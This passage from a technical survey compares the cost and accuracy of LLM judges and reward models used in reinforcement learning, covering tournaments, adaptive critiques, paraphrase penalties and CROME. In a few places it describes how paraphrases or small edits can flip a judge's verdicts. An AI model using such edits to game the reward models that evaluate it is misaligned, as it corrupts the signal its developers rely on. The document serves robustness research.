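| All pairs, both orders, letter only | 56 | 84,000 | 56 |
| All pairs, both orders, with a critique | 56 | 84,000 | 56,000 |

Generating output usually takes more computing time than reading input, because a language model can process input tokens in parallel but must generate output tokens one at a time. In the last row, the judge generates 56,000 tokens to assess 4,000 tokens of responses. In reinforcement learning, it would therefore generate 14 times as many tokens as the policy it is training.

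The gap widens with the number of responses. For 16 responses, the scalar model reads 16,000 tokens, while the pairwise judge needs 240 calls and reads 360,000. Averaging several critiques also takes many tokens. A pointwise judge that writes eight critiques of each of the eight responses produces 64,000 tokens, more than the pairwise judge in the last row produces.

Some of the reading is repeated, because all 56 pairwise inputs can begin with the same prompt and each response comes first in seven of them. A server that stores its calculations for shared beginnings processes the prompt once, each response once in first position, and the second response in all 56 calls. This reduces the pairwise judge's reading from 84,000 tokens to 32,500, and the scalar model's from 8,000 to 4,500. It does not reduce the work of generating critiques, since each one is new text.

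### Fewer comparisons

A tournament saves computation by comparing only some of the pairs. A knockout among eight responses takes seven comparisons, or 14 calls with each pair in both orders, so the judge reads 21,000 tokens. But one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. If the best response wins each match 80% of the time, it wins all three rounds only 51% of the time. A knockout also gives little information about the order of the losers, which GRPO needs.

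In the report-writing experiment by Yang and colleagues, a single knockout tournament, which takes 7 comparisons per group, did almost as well by the end of training as comparing all 28 pairs. The design with the highest final score ran four knockouts per group, which takes 28 comparisons, as many as comparing every pair.

A Swiss-style schedule, like the one Xu and colleagues used for leaderboards, eliminates no responses. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, used one to train models that fix software bugs. For n attempts, where n is at least five, the schedule has ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 rounds, up to a maximum of n − 1. The first two rows of the table give their published counts, and the last two follow from the same rule.

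| Responses | All pairs | Scheduled comparisons | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 28 | 20 | 29 |
| 16 | 120 | 48 | 60 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 256 | 87 |

The saving is modest for the group sizes common in GRPO but large for best-of-64 selection. For eight responses, 20 comparisons, each in a single order, require reading 30,000 tokens.

In this experiment, the policy itself was the judge. It compared only attempts that had failed the same task's tests, and its verdicts added a small bonus or penalty to the test result. Qwen3-14B's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, rose from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400 training steps. Random bonuses of the same size, tested in a shorter run, did not help, so the verdicts must have carried some information. The experiment does not show how much is lost by using the schedule instead of a full set of pairs, because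 it did not compare the two. The schedule also puts each pair in a random order instead of running both orders, so position bias can still decide individual comparisons.

### A pointwise judge that learns from pairs

A developer can also avoid pairwise calls by training a generative judge to score one response at a time. Training data for this is hard to get, because people usually say which of two responses is better and seldom give reliable scores. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge from these comparisons alone.

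For each pair in the training data, the judge writes four critiques of the better response and four of the worse one, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. Its input contains only one response at a time. Suppose the better response gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the worse one gets 7, 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 6.75 and 5.5. A critique of the better response earns a reward of 1 if its score is above 5.5, and −1 otherwise, so the 8 and both 7s earn 1 and the 5 earns −1. A critique of the worse response earns 1 if its score is below 6.75, so only the 7 earns −1. If annotators called the better response "much better", its scores must be at least a full point above the other average to earn 1, and the worse response's scores at least a full point below. GRPO then makes the rewarded critiques more likely.

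Training collapsed with an alternative reward that grew with the gap between the scores. The judge's scores kept moving further apart even after their order was correct, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably made this worse.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of judge from Qwen3-32B on the same data and hardware, then used each to train a policy. The pairwise judge follows the RM-R1 method of writing out its reasoning before choosing between two responses.

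| Judge | Training the judge (hours) | Training the policy (hours) | Total (hours) | Judge's time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 21 | 38 | 59 | 133 |
| Pairwise, RM-R1 | 60 | 108 | 168 | 560 |
| Pointwise, IRPM | 82 | 47 | 129 | 210 |

IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise judge but shortens policy training by 61 hours. A developer who trains several policies with the same judge spends the extra 22 hours only once. The scalar model still takes the least time, but it is only nine hours faster than IRPM during policy training, a far smaller gap than one would expect from token counts alone.

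The two judges that write critiques, IRPM and a pairwise generative judge, were more accurate than the scalar model. With Qwen3-32B and the same roughly 21,000 training pairs, they averaged 77.1% and 77.7% across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 71.6% for the scalar model. IRPM scored 3.5 points higher than the pairwise judge on JudgeBench, a difference of only about 12 of the 350 pairs, but 4.7 points lower on RM-Bench, the style test. Avoiding pairwise calls may therefore have made IRPM less resistant to style, even though it removed any dependence on the order of the responses.

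In the same work, an 8-billion-parameter version trained to output only a score averaged 71.6% on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, compared with 74.0% for the version that also wrote critiques. The version with critiques scored 3.6 points higher on JudgeBench but only 1.1 points higher on RM-Bench, a small gain for writing hundreds of tokens per response.

IRPM's scores remain noisy. Averaging eight scores per response raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4% and cut the share of ties from 8.2% to 0.5%. Ties counted as half correct, so resolving the removed ties correctly would have added at most 3.9 points. Some of the 4.2-point gain must therefore come from less noise. But the judge has to write eight times as much to produce eight scores, which would use up the saving over pairwise judging.

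The policy results show the same trade-off. With a single score per response, IRPM raised a 7-billion-parameter policy from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. With four scores per response, the policy reached 56.6% and beat the one trained with RM-R1, but IRPM then used about as much compute as the pairwise judges. Neither setting combined lower compute with a win over RM-R1. Multiple-choice results are also weak evidence about open-ended writing, where style has more influence on a judge.

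### Writing a critique only when it is needed

Many comparisons are easy, and a critique of an easy pair usually adds little. In CAMEL, Zhu and colleagues have the judge write a critique only when its confidence is low. The judge first outputs a letter as its verdict. If its confidence score, the log-ratio described earlier, is at least 5 (odds of about 148 to 1 between the two letters), that verdict is final. Otherwise the judge writes a critique and gives a second verdict.

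The judge has to learn to revise its first verdict, so the training data contain every pair twice, once with "A" as the forced first verdict and once with "B". A judge that always repeated its first verdict would be right exactly half the time. Training rewards only the final verdict.

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's confidence both by the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B" and by how little probability the judge gives to other tokens. If both measures are below their thresholds, the system appends "tie" to the input, a word the judge has learned to follow with step-by-step reasoning. The system reuses the calculations it has already done for the rest of the input.

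The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench when the judge writes its reasoning never, only when unsure, or always.

| Judge | Never (%) | When unsure (%) | Always (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, 14 billion parameters | 76.8 | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| Fast-Slow, 4 billion parameters | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Fast-Slow, 8 billion parameters | 77.6 | 84.3 | 84.2 |

CAMEL keeps about 70% of the gain from critiques while skipping them on 67% of RewardBench pairs, 59% of RM-Bench pairs and 34% of JudgeBench pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow judge keeps the entire gain but saves only 22.5% of the tokens. On a single GPU, its average time per pair falls from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. A verdict without reasoning takes about 0.12 seconds.

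These designs make each comparison require less computation but leave the number of comparisons unchanged. At 19.1 seconds each, the 56 comparisons among eight responses would take about 18 minutes if the processor handled them one at a time. Batching would shorten this considerably, but running all 56 comparisons for each prompt would still take a lot of computation in a training run with thousands of prompts.

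The best confidence threshold depends on the task. The next table shows how CAMEL's accuracy and average output change with the threshold. The table's accuracies at a threshold of 5 differ from CAMEL's main results by 2 to 3 points, so comparing rows is safer than relying on any one figure.

| Threshold | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.5%, 105 tokens | 81.3%, 219 tokens | 65.6%, 610 tokens |
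| 5 | 94.2%, 298 tokens | 84.9%, 505 tokens | 67.1%, 1,114 tokens |
| 7 | 94.3%, 560 tokens | 87.2%, 784 tokens | 66.0%, 1,459 tokens |

On RM-Bench, raising the threshold from 3 to 7 improves the score by 5.9 points and uses 565 more tokens per pair. On RewardBench, the score rises by only 0.8 points for 455 extra tokens. On JudgeBench, the highest threshold uses the most tokens and scores slightly lower than the middle one.

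The main weakness of both designs is that they skip reasoning on some verdicts that are confident but wrong. Among the RM-Bench pairs on which CAMEL skipped the critique, 12.5% of verdicts were wrong, and a critique would have corrected 385 of those 877 errors. On JudgeBench, 22.9% of the confident verdicts were wrong, though a critique would have corrected only 8 of those 48 errors. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge made such errors less often. It skipped reasoning on 5,687 of 14,632 comparisons and was wrong on 214 of them, 64 of which reasoning would have corrected.

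A bias can make a judge confident in a wrong verdict. If the judge strongly favours a confident tone or a neat layout, the gap between its two letter probabilities will be large, and the system will skip the critique that might have found the fault. The threshold for skipping the critique also gives small edits another way to change the verdict. If the threshold is 5, a paraphrase that moves the log-ratio from 5.1 to 4.9 barely changes the judge's confidence, but it triggers a critique that may reverse the verdict.

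One safeguard that needs little extra compute would be to get the letter with the responses in both orders and write a critique when the two verdicts disagree. In the example with 500-token responses, this adds 1,500 tokens of reading per pair and almost no writing. The results of Shaik and colleagues suggest that this would often select the right cases for a critique, since verdicts that flipped with the order were right only about half the time.

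A scalar model can offer similar accuracy without generating any text. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 83.2% on the same three tests, compared with 84.3% for the Fast-Slow judge of the same size. It is slightly ahead on RewardBench and JudgeBench and 5.3 points behind on RM-Bench. However, it was trained on millions of pairs, while the Fast-Slow judge was trained on 20,000. A developer without millions of pairs can get similar accuracy from a judge that generates text on hard comparisons, which takes a little more computation each time.

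### Penalising a change of score under paraphrase

All the methods so far leave the judge's sensitivity to wording untouched or rely on a critique to overcome it. The researchers behind *reWordBench* tried to train the sensitivity away. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations, and trained a scalar model with the loss

(s(response) − rating)² + α × (s(response) − s(paraphrase))².

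The first term of the loss is ordinary regression on human ratings. The second is a penalty that grows with the difference between the scores for a response and its paraphrase, weighted by α, which is usually 10. Suppose a response has a rating of 4, and the model gives it 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.2. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, so bringing the two scores together can reduce the loss far more than getting closer to the rating. Without the first term, the model could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every response the same score.

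On ordinary chat, the penalty roughly halved the average loss of accuracy under the benchmark's changes, from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but it also lowered accuracy on unedited questions from 93.6% to 90.5%. The table shows accuracy for all four groups of questions, and its last column gives the share of inputs that must be as distorted as the benchmark's before the penalty improves overall accuracy. On chat, the penalised model loses 3.1 points on unedited inputs and gains 4.3 on edited ones, so the two models are equally accurate when 3.1 / (3.1 + 4.3) = 42% of inputs are edited.

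| Questions | Unedited, standard (%) | Unedited, penalised (%) | Edited, standard (%) | Edited, penalised (%) | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 42 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 54 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 35 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 | never |

On safety questions, the penalised model is less accurate on both original and changed inputs. Its accuracy falls less when the inputs change only because it starts lower. The training data contain no examples aimed at safety, which may explain the lower accuracy.

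The break-even shares are high, but they may exaggerate the drawback of greater stability. RewardBench contains shortcuts, such as the LaTeX box around every correct mathematical answer. A model that stops relying on them will lose accuracy on the unedited questions without getting worse at judging answers.

Training on paraphrases alone made the model more stable under typos, distracting text and other changes absent from its training, but the benefit for paraphrases themselves was uneven. The loss from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on difficult chat, and it rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on reasoning. The responses in difficult pairs often differ in one small detail, so a model that has learned to treat similar texts alike may have trouble telling them apart, even if its judgements are stable under rewording.

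A milder method adds paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings as the originals and uses no penalty. On chat, this reduced the drop to 12.2 points and lowered the score on unedited questions by only 0.6 points. On difficult chat, the score fell by 3.1 points on unedited questions and rose by only 0.5 on edited ones.

### Does the penalty lead to better responses?

The researchers had a Llama 3 policy write 64 responses to each prompt. The standard and penalised reward models each selected one, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared the two selections. The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of the policy on each reward model's selections, again from 64 candidates per prompt, and compared single responses from the two resulting policies. Responses obtained with the penalised model won more often in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%.

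A language model judged these comparisons, so a preference for longer answers could have produced the result. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 100 to 250 comparisons per setting in which the two responses differed by at most three tokens. Responses obtained with the penalised model won 58% and 57% of these in the two best-of-64 tests and 52% after fine-tuning. The standard error is about 3 percentage points with 250 comparisons and 5 with 100, so the advantage in the best-of-64 tests is probably real, but the advantage after fine-tuning could easily be chance.

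The best-of-64 result is still informative because the penalised model is the less accurate of the two on unedited RewardBench questions. Picking the top-scoring response from 64 candidates favours responses whose wording the judge overrates, so a judge with smaller errors of this kind can pick better responses even if it ranks ordinary pairs slightly less accurately.

The experiment does not show whether the penalty helps in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move towards wordings that none of the 64 candidates contained. The penalty also covers only the variations that a paraphrasing model produces. That model was prompted to keep the style of the original, so the judge gets little direct practice in ignoring a change of tone. All the extra work comes before deployment, when every training response needs a paraphrase and a second score. At judging time, the penalised model needs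 no more computation than any other scalar model.

### Teaching sensitivity and invariance together

A judge trained only to ignore changes may also ignore changes that matter. To prevent this, CROME, a training method by Srivastava and colleagues, creates two kinds of extra training pairs.

The first kind trains the reward model to respond to the qualities that should decide its verdict, such as factual accuracy and relevance. A large language model lists these qualities, then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. If the rewrite introduces a factual error, the original gets the label "better".

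The second kind teaches invariance. The method attaches two responses to an unrelated question and labels the pair a "tie", because neither response answers the question and their differences in length, layout and tone should not matter. Training pushes the predicted probability that one is preferred towards 50%, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means equal scores. Nobody has to list the biases in advance, which is an advantage over training against particular styles. That approach overcorrected for lists and flattery in experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The method then keeps mainly the extra pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

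CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. The paraphrase penalty, by contrast, lowered accuracy on safety. CROME also improved best-of-N selection on RewardBench prompts, the safety test WildGuardTest and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The improvement held as N grew, which suggests the judge also resists some rare flaws that appear only among many samples.

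In the comparison of matched 9-billion-parameter models described earlier, Srivastava and colleagues found the scalar model 1.5 points ahead on the rebuilt *reWordBench* before CROME and the pairwise model 2.9 points ahead after it. The pairwise model gained 4.4 points more from CROME, so a ranking of the two forms under ordinary training may not hold after training for robustness. The pairwise model possibly gained more because it reads both versions of a rewritten response at once and can learn directly from the difference, while a scalar model has to learn the difference through two separate scores.

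The method depends on the language model that writes the extra pairs. If that model treats flattery as helpful, its "improved" responses will be more flattering, and the judge will learn to reward flattery. The tie pairs could also teach a reward model a shortcut, which is to give equal scores whenever the responses do not fit the question and still favour long answers whenever they do. The gains on the rebuilt benchmark suggest that the judges learned more than this shortcut, but they don't rule it out for every bias.

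### Repairing verdicts without retraining

The sparse-autoencoder repair described earlier, from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, does not change the reward model's weights. It adds little computation compared with generating a critique, but the developer needs access to the model's internals, an autoencoder for that model and examples of the input edits it should correct for.

Its learned correction works mainly against added phrases. Suppressing the suspicious features did more against paraphrase, restoring 29.5% of the reversed verdicts, but it spoiled 14.2% of the correct verdicts on unedited pairs. Suppose a share f of the pairs that the model would normally judge correctly arrive in a wording that reverses its verdict. Suppression then helps overall only if

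0.295 × f > 0.142 × (1 − f),

which requires f to be above about 32%. A paraphrase search that targets the judge can reach this level, as it did with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary rewording probably stays below it for most judges, so a developer who left the suppression on all the time would lose more correct verdicts than it saved.
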